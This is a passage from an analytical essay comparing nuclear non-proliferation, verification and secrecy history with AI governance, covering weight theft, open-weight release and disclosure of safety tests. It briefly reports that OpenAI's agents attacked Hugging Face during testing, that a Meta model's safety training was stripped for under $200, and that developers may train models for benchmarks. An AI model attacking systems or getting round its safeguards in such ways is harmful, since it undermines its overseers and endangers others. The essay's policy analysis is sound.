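North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It suspended the withdrawal with one day to go, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002. The following January, North Korea again announced its withdrawal and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

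The inspectors had caught the discrepancy fourteen years before the test, so detection was not the weak point. No government found a combination of threats and rewards that would make North Korea stop, and the treaty gave it a legal way to withdraw. North Korea still shows no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

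Iran built up its stock of enriched uranium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. To bring natural uranium to 90 percent, which is weapons-grade, a plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms, and it has already removed 988 of them at 60 percent. At that level, the stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

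Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Almost a year later, the United States was accusing Iran of refusing to let inspectors into them, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. In November 2026, Perry World House judged that efforts to destroy the facilities and coerce Iran into negotiating away its nuclear programme had so far not succeeded.

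This supports the claim by Panda and LaRoche that the nuclear order has always depended on the great powers' readiness to use force. It also shows that using force can leave inspectors knowing less. Before the strikes, the IAEA could estimate Iran's most sensitive stock to within a few kilograms. Without access to the bombed sites, inspectors can't confirm what has happened to any material there.

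Iran was also at the centre of the failed NPT review in May 2026. The conference can adopt a final document only if every member agrees, and it last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators cut the draft repeatedly but could not save it. They removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START, Geo News reported.

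Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's outcome on deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. He thinks future conferences should not focus on such disputes. This may be too hopeful, because six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects.

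Even so, a failed review conference is weak evidence about how the regime works day to day. The treaty stays in force without a final document, and the inspection agreements don't depend on one. For AI governance, the conference is mainly a warning about requiring unanimity, which gives every member a veto, including the member whose conduct the others want to criticise.

### A line that states negotiated

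Part of the dispute with Iran is over where peaceful use ends. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment. Iran says the right includes it, and American governments have often said it does not. In 2015, Iran and six other powers agreed to temporary limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and a stock of 300 kilograms, neither of which was determined by physics.

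Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, uses this kind of history to answer people who say nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements over where that line was. States drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

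The line between permitted and forbidden uses has also moved. The NPT of 1968 promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. India called its first test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. The test-ban treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

Röhrlich adds that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about nuclear energy's future as policymakers now are about AI's, and that several of them thought the spread of the bomb was unstoppable. Some of Eisenhower's motives for "Atoms for Peace" had little to do with safety, such as legitimising nuclear technology despite its risks and shaping the new world order.

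Her reply shows that AI rules need not wait for a natural boundary. But nuclear negotiators were setting limits on a physical scale that already existed. Two rival laboratories can test the same uranium sample and get the same enrichment percentage, and a higher percentage always means less work left before a bomb. AI negotiators would have to agree on the scale as well as the limit. Training compute is the usual candidate, but it is a much rougher guide to what a model can do than enrichment is to how close uranium is to use in a bomb.

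### What the comparison encourages

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards advanced AI. Gibbons cites this as one of several examples of people using the wartime project as a model for AI policy. The original project began with a letter that Leo Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany could be building a bomb. Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. By the end of 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work on the American one continued. A government that starts an AI project out of fear of China may find it just as hard to stop if the fear proves exaggerated.

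It is hard to show that the phrase "Manhattan Project" makes anyone race, because companies and governments had commercial and military reasons to hurry anyway. Altman also uses another part of nuclear history to argue for restraint. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, makes a narrower criticism, of the image of sudden, total destruction. It recommends thinking of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests far from the war. A government that prepares for a single explosion may overlook damage that spreads slowly from one system to another.

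Horowitz and Kahn worry more about false hope. They argue that export controls give governments time before competitors catch up, but that governments expecting to hold competitors back permanently may not plan how to use that time. They would rather build on existing bodies and agreements, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea.

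Some of these models are at least as strict as a nuclear one. The drug regulator supervises human trials and keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Similar supervision of AI could cover the testing stage, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The aviation convention is weaker in that it exempts military aircraft.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. American law could reach many of the leading developers without a treaty, but it could not bind their Chinese competitors.

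## The case for borrowing methods and warnings, not institutions

Supporters of the middle position accept most of what Horowitz, Kahn and other sceptics say about how AI differs from nuclear technology, but they still expect to learn from the nuclear record. The two camps differ little. Panda and LaRoche argue against the analogy in their essay, yet in Minval Politika's version they call history a productive starting point that contains no ready template. In his essay with McKeon, Panda names verification as one area where the comparison still offers some guidance.

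### How scholars use the comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, looked for scholarship that draws lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and policy reports, then checked their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

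These filters probably removed many critics, because someone who thinks the analogy is worthless is unlikely to study a nuclear case closely and then base recommendations on it. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but not of how many think it is worth using.

Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, where several authors study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945
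- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model and a frequent target
- domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is usually the nuclear power station

Work on domestic regulation is fairly optimistic, perhaps because a government can license its own industry without a rival's consent. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a preset limit, as nuclear operators must.

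Hatz's main finding is that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow its vocabulary. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled an AI race by combining the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, with the patent race, which rewards whoever finishes first. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. This result would be useful even if AI had no physical similarity to nuclear weapons.

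Other authors use nuclear history as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not see AI rules as fair if the rules lock in one country's lead. Hatz adds that differences between the fields can also be instructive, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

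The history also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues used the Acheson-Lilienthal report as a precedent for discussing an international monopoly on advanced chips. The benefit is modest because both proposals from the 1940s failed. They show that serious people once considered international control, but not that it can work.

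### Advice from nuclear verification

Panda and McKeon first warn people designing checks on AI against worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to ignore the worst scenario, and fear of a Soviet first strike never stopped influencing American plans. A government that demands certainty against such scenarios will probably reject any workable inspection scheme. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a full test ban and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable.

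How much doubt about compliance is tolerable depends on what one violation could achieve. One hidden missile among thousands would hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers, but an undeclared training run might change the balance between rivals today if even a small lead in AI proved decisive. Worst-case thinking is therefore harder to dismiss for AI than it was for late Cold War arsenals.

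Panda and McKeon also want negotiators to take definitions seriously, calling them "really annoying (and critical)". For example, the 1972 missile freeze barred each side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, and American critics considered this a breach even though the text set no clear limit. Negotiators on AI would have to decide whether later rounds of training count towards a compute threshold, and whether two runs that start from the same weights count as one.

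Governments should also start the technical work on verification even when an agreement looks unlikely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a scalable verification system may take a few years of intense effort. Governments that waited for a treaty before starting could end up with one that nobody could verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) adds that early research can reduce the costs and security concerns that stand in the way of an agreement. Both sources come from the same Oxford institute, so they count as one opinion.

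The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because early technical work gave governments a way to check a test ban but could not make them bring one into force. Seismologists from rival blocs began designing a network to detect nuclear tests in 1976, twenty years before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The network has detected all six North Korean tests, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

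Finally, Panda and McKeon advise assembling technical advisers. They think AI and nuclear specialists should talk to each other more, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also stresses the importance of expert networks, which helped to design nuclear safeguards. He warns that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than scientists on government nuclear programmes were. The people best qualified to advise a government will often work for the companies it wants to inspect.

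McNamara thinks the debate has borrowed too selectively from arms control. One neglected idea is "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps pressing others to match it. He suggests that the European Union might begin, partly because it is behind in AI and would benefit from a slower race. But being behind also makes it a weak candidate, because the United States and China don't see it as a dangerous competitor and would have little reason to respond if it held back.

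### Small agreements and precise questions

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 doubted that anyone could transplant the nuclear non-proliferation regime to AI in one step. They saw more promise in small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments and regular meetings of experts, which might grow into something stronger. They also noted that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate or how leaders make decisions in a crisis. The Federation attributes these views to "participants" and "several speakers" without saying how many people held them, so they are best read as the general mood among specialists.

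The most useful recommendation was to specify which AI system is under discussion, what job it does and what control humans keep over it. Participants complained that debate becomes unproductive when people treat "AI" as a single object.

In a background paper for the meeting, Panda notes that the IAEA could derive its "significant quantity" of plutonium largely from physics. A comparable figure for compute is much harder to find, because data, training methods and design also affect what an AI system can do. Panda also thinks AI may never have an event like Hiroshima, which made it clear to the whole world that the technology had arrived. The arrival of the Soviet bomb was less obvious. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first test in August 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon, and President Truman appears to have remained doubtful well after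 that year. If states agreed to limits that applied only after some AI breakthrough, they would also need a way to settle whether it had happened.

### Matching the rules to the technology

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the choice of precedent for governing a given kind of AI should depend on how costly it is to develop, how dangerous it is, and whether it needs physical assets that governments can monitor. His RAND report compares four technologies, which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI.

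| Technology | Serious danger? | Costly to enter? | Controllable physical assets? | Who made the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments, through treaties and inspections |
| Internet | No | Decreasingly | Yes | Mostly private engineers and standards bodies |
| Encryption products | Yes | No | No | The US government, through export controls it later dropped |
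| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Scientists first, then public authorities |

He uses encryption as a warning. For about two decades, the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Motivated users abroad obtained it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost business. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023.

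A frontier training run fits the nuclear row fairly well. The run described earlier needed ten thousand top-end chips, housed in buildings that inspectors could visit, and the resulting model might be dangerous. Vermeer thinks something like an IAEA might help with AI of this kind, provided governments agree on the danger.

If the developer then publishes the weights, two or three of the same chips are enough to run the model. Entry now costs far less, and the hardware fits under a desk. The model is at least as dangerous as before, but it now belongs in the encryption row. Vermeer tells policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

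For AI that is cheap but dangerous, he looks to genetic engineering. Scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments until a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in 1975. But genetic engineers work with cells and patients, often in laboratories that regulators can inspect, while someone can run a downloaded model without a laboratory. Nuclear-style rules for a dangerous model therefore have to take effect before its release. They also have to prevent theft, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one.

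Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how dangerous AI is, which Vermeer's rule doesn't settle. Horowitz and Kahn could accept the rule, rate the danger as modest and choose ordinary technical standards, while O'Keefe could accept it and choose export controls.

### One history, several readings

The world has been through the nuclear age only once. Hatz cites Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can check how the Cold War would have gone without the NPT. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn about drawing conclusions from a single case and possible biases in the historical record. Survivor bias is a particular problem. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, few people would now recommend the institutions of the time as a model, although their designers would have been just as able.

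Perry World House thinks governments are unlikely to succeed in rebuilding the treaty system of the superpower era now that there are three nuclear "peers". So some lessons from nuclear arms control may no longer apply even to nuclear weapons.

Scholars can reduce the problem by dividing the history into smaller cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares verification across three types of nuclear agreement. According to Hatz, it concludes that the difficulties of verification for AI might become manageable if states concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) works on measuring how intensive verification was, using arms control datasets. Comparing cases is better than arguing from anecdotes, but the cases are not independent, since the same two superpowers negotiated many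 of the agreements. A collection of agreements also leaves out those that rivals failed to conclude.

Adding other technologies to the comparison also creates selection problems. Vermeer calls Asilomar a widely recognised success and notes that a Soviet delegation joined the consensus there. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques. Vermeer deliberately treats biological weapons as a separate subject, which makes Asilomar look like a clearer success than it was.

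People can also easily pick a lesson that suits a conclusion they have already reached. The Center for Humane Technology, which wants urgent work on AI verification technology, says nuclear non-proliferation happened "largely because of technology". Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to verification were political. Both can cite real events. Satellites made it possible to check the missile limits of 1972, but the test-ban treaty still isn't in force even though it has a working detection network.

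The failure of the Baruch Plan is open to even more interpretations. Boudreaux and colleagues stress Soviet fear of American dominance, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. People can cite the same failure to argue for fairer terms, faster diplomacy or more openness.

### When a nuclear lesson fails to transfer

One objection to Hatz's defence of the comparison is that it seems to make the comparison useful whatever happens, since a nuclear policy serves as a model if it suits AI and as a warning if it doesn't. But a particular lesson can still be shown not to apply to AI, provided that its proponent explains what made the nuclear measure work. Vermeer does this when he says the nuclear model will be less applicable if AI has no comparable physical assets.

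The way to test whether a lesson from nuclear arms control applies to AI is to identify the condition a nuclear measure is thought to have depended on, then look for nuclear cases where that condition was missing. If the measure worked in those cases too, it probably did not depend on that condition. If it failed, the lesson transfers only if AI meets the condition or has a substitute for it.

IAEA accounting can reveal a diversion because plutonium taken from a declared stock leaves a shortfall. The accounting missed Iraq's enrichment effort, which supports this explanation because Iraq had not declared that effort. Copying an AI model's weights leaves no shortfall, so the method fails for weights unless something else exposes the copying, such as close monitoring of data leaving a building. The method might work for chips, since taking them does leave a shortfall.

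The advice to prepare early depends on verification tools taking years to build, which seems true in both fields. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up the development of verification technology even though they aren't certain that slowing AI development would be worthwhile. If the technology proves unnecessary, governments will have wasted only some research money, whereas they may spend decades trying to reform an unsuitable institution they copied.

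## Does secrecy make a dangerous technology safer?

Governments and scientists have tried to keep many kinds of nuclear information secret since the 1930s, with varying success. Secrecy worked best when only a few people knew a result that a rival had got wrong. It worked badly against spies inside a project, and it sometimes hid errors from people who could have corrected them. AI developers now have to decide what to publish about their algorithms, model weights, test results, safety methods and accidents, and the nuclear record doesn't support treating all five the same way.

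### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, which would make it possible. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard wanted to interest the British authorities and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. The British took little interest because Szilard couldn't yet name a process that would sustain the reaction.

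News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Uranium could sustain a chain reaction only if each fission released enough neutrons, so the number released became the result worth hiding. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a plan for journals to register each paper when it arrived, so that its authors kept the credit, but delay printing it. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies in the meantime. British and American physicists agreed to help, and Fermi reluctantly went along.

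Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join Szilard's plan for secrecy. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared that losing credit would cost them the money for reactor research. A news release had also misled them into thinking that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April, the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote to theirs. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the article appeared (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*), so Szilard's plan had gained almost no time.

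Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi had found that graphite would work. Szilard and other colleagues persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists later overestimated how many neutrons graphite absorbs and turned to heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing how a reactor could make what we now call plutonium. That summer a committee of physicists began screening American papers on fission before publication, without a government order.

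Weart thinks publishing the graphite result might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a leading American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice. In a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised in the institute's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace concludes that he probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

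The screening committee had an easier job than a similar committee for AI would have, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, whose editor cooperated. AI researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it.

### The Manhattan Project and its spies

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942. It put fences around the sites, censored letters and divided the work into compartments, so that people knew only what their own jobs required. The main purpose was to hide the project from Germany, writes Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*

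The spies who did the most damage worked for the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Wellerstein writes in *Why spy?* (2015) that Army security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but caught no spies there. Historians took 70 years to identify one of the spies, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Stalin is said to have known about the project long before Harry Truman did.

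Ord lists what the Soviet Union learned from its spies. The most useful items corrected a mistake or revealed a shortcut.

| Date | What Soviet intelligence learned | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | The main findings of a British study that judged a bomb feasible | Soviet officials had them about as early as American scientists did |
| March 1943 | A reactor can run on natural uranium | Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that it needed enriched uranium |
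| March 1943 | Such a reactor makes plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | Soviet physicists had not found this route themselves |
| September and October 1945 | Detailed plans for the implosion bomb | They covered one of the hardest parts of the engineering |

The usual estimate is that spying shortened the Soviet programme by one to two years. In 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who puts the total at two years, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of having to wait until August 1945.

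Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time the spies saved. Soviet scientists redid all the work, and they had to work out most of uranium and plutonium production without the spies' help. Soviet leaders also distrusted the intelligence they received. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, suspected the 1941 reports were a trick to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end.

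Forecasts from the time don't settle the question either. In 1946, physicists expected the Soviet Union to take about five years to build a bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about two years earlier than they expected. Spying was only one reason. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

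Some information leaked without spies. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans had a bomb project when prominent physicists stopped publishing. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme.

Secrecy also slowed the Americans down. Lyman Briggs, who ran their early uranium committee, filed the British study away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had responded, and his visit helped start the full American effort.

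Secrecy also made some of the work more dangerous. Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge didn't know that storing too much uranium together could set off a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the uranium was for, and scientists from Los Alamos had to insist that the staff learn the physics.

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A few colleagues checked the calculations and concluded that it could not, but wartime secrecy ruled out external review. Ord thinks a handful of scientists from one country shouldn't have made that judgment for everyone. He notes that in 1954, American weapons scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to a test called Castle Bravo, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. Outside reviewers might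 have missed the lithium error too, but because of secrecy, the wartime scientists couldn't find out whether others would spot a mistake in their work.

### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr thought secrecy between allies would lead to an arms race. In 1944, he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill dismissed the idea. That September, the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the project secret and look into Bohr's activities.

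Ord thinks the proposal would have done little harm, because the Soviet Union was already learning about the bomb from its spies, though Churchill and Roosevelt didn't know how much it had learned. It is unclear whether Stalin would have cooperated if they had told him honestly about the project. But because they hid it and he learned of it from spies, he had good reason to think that his allies meant to use the bomb as leverage.

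Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, made a more practical argument to Truman in September 1945. He wrote that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He argued that espionage would give Russia much of the American work anyway, while Americans would learn little about Russia's. Bush wanted to exchange scientific knowledge with Russia, but not details of bomb construction and manufacturing.

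Bohr went further in an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, calling for free access to information in every country. He hoped governments with nothing to hide would have less reason to fear one another. The Korean War began sixteen days later. His proposal required Stalin to open a closed society, and Bohr had no way to make him do it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, argue that secrecy can undermine the trust cooperation needs.

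### What the United States published and what it kept

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had commissioned it because thousands of scientists would soon go home and talk. The report made clear what they could discuss without risking prison. It described how to separate uranium isotopes and make plutonium but omitted implosion. Anyone could buy a copy, and Arms Control Wonk (2011) mentions one that a former US official bought for 35 cents.

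Ord judges that the report would have helped most countries a great deal but gave the Soviet Union little it didn't already know. One exception was reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The first edition had a sentence about it, which the censors removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and saw from the deletion which problem the Americans wanted to hide.

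The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, unless officials released it. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people had probably drafted the clause. The act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This damaged Britain's trust and delayed its bomb by a few years at most, since it had built its own by 1952.

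The government was often bad at keeping its own secrets. The public learned of the hydrogen bomb project because Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned it on television, as World History Encyclopedia's *Restricted Data* notes. Fuchs then confessed to spying in January 1950. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), his case definitely influenced President Truman's second order on the hydrogen bomb that year. A government that discovers a leak may respond by speeding up the secret project.

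The United States relaxed its secrecy in the 1950s. Under "Atoms for Peace" and the revised Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it shared much of its reactor knowledge with companies and foreign governments. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists presented about a thousand papers, including details of how to separate plutonium from spent fuel. This gave engineers in many countries the same basic knowledge of reactors. It also helped India, which used this separation method and a reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. The information was useful to India because it had also received the reactor.

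The last major test of Restricted Data came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material and interviews. The government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing his article. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter from another amateur that contained similar information. By suing, officials had confirmed that Morland was close to the truth. Nobody has shown that his article helped any state build a hydrogen bomb.

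Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information rarely determines whether a country succeeds in building a bomb. Cost, politics, alliances and sabotage usually explain more. He takes seriously the argument that secrecy may slow a country down and leave more time for diplomacy. Groves, similarly, expected secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for others to build, but never to deny it to them permanently.

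Wellerstein weighs this against the damage to public debate. The American stockpile passed 31,000 warheads in the 1960s, and most citizens had little idea of its size. He thinks the habit of leaving nuclear questions to people with clearances helped the stockpile grow. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he warns that secrecy has produced a bubble of groupthink.

### AI algorithms and model weights

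In the same interview, Wellerstein says that a bomb design is useless without factories and skilled workers, whereas the code of a computer virus is the finished technology. An AI algorithm resembles the bomb design, because whoever learns it still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model. Model weights are closer to the virus, because they are the finished product of training.

Algorithms are hard to keep secret for long. Ord expects that even with Los Alamos-level security, key AI ideas would reach rivals about two months to two years after a breakthrough. He therefore argues against leaving safety research until just before developers reach very powerful AI, because the leader might not have enough time left to do it. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers abroad, but suggests that a belief in open technology might similarly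 motivate leakers.

Rivals may not even need a leak to catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model with an account of its own method. OpenAI's release had shown that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. One example can't establish a typical delay, so a useful study would record, for many withheld methods, when rivals first had an equivalent and whether they copied it or found it themselves. If the usual delay is a few months, a company can't rely on keeping its algorithms secret to gain years for safety work.

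Stealing a model's weights would save a rival far more effort than stealing an idea. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that defending against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would have a better chance of noticing. The IAEA's detection-time goals have a similar aim. Anthropic didn't claim that its measures would stop every state.

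Models and trade secrets have already escaped in several ways:

- In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to selected researchers.
- In 2024, Mistral, a French developer, said that a customer's employee had leaked an older model of its own.
- In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.
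- In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a form of copying called distillation.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, but distillation is a real limit on secrecy, because a company that sells access to a model can't hide the model's answers. A lack of reported thefts would also be weak evidence of a laboratory's security, since no one identified the wartime spies at Los Alamos until years after the war. Attacks by hired testers would be better evidence, provided someone independent of the company set the tests and saw the results.

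### Open-weight models

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, depend on the method. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025, but the two estimates used different measures. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in December 2025. Benchmark scores may understate the gap if some developers train their models for the tests.

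On any of these figures, restrictions on a closed model give the world months to prepare before similar abilities become freely available. The value of those months depends on how people use them. A software company could use the closed model to find and fix security flaws in its products before criminals have a similarly capable open model. Those months would help much less against a pathogen with no vaccine.

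The case for publishing a model's weights is strong. Outside researchers can study how the model works internally, which they can't do through a company's server. Hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and users don't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or cut them off. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

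The main objection to publishing a model, besides the fact that nobody can withdraw it afterward, is that users can easily remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a Meta model for less than $200. A closed model's owner can suspend a dangerous user or fix a fault for everyone at once, but an open model's developer can do neither. The history of Restricted Data offers limited reassurance, because physical obstacles stopped people who had read about bombs from building them, and someone with a downloaded model faces fewer such obstacles.

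Developers can test for some of the risks of an open-weight model before releasing it. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it was still less capable than one of the company's closed models. The same year, researchers from the AI Security Institute and the non-profit EleutherAI removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

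Controlled trials would provide the decisive evidence. One group would use the open model, stripped of its safeguards, to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Another group would attempt the same task with only the internet and the models already available. If the first group did no better, the case for withholding the weights on those grounds would be weak. If it did much better, the developer should keep them private, so the trial has to come before release.

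### Test results, safety methods and accidents

Governments and customers need to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but publishing the exact test prompts and outputs could help an attacker. Developers also have to keep some test questions private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. It therefore makes sense to publish the method and overall result, and to show the sensitive details only to independent evaluators. Cutting details from a document can also reveal what the cut was meant to hide, as happened when one sentence was removed from the Smyth Report.

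In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a report on its safety tests. A delay like this leaves the public without the results when people start using the model, and it protects no dangerous detail if the same information is published later. A company that wants to justify keeping a category of results secret could show which detail would help an attacker and let outside specialists check the claim.

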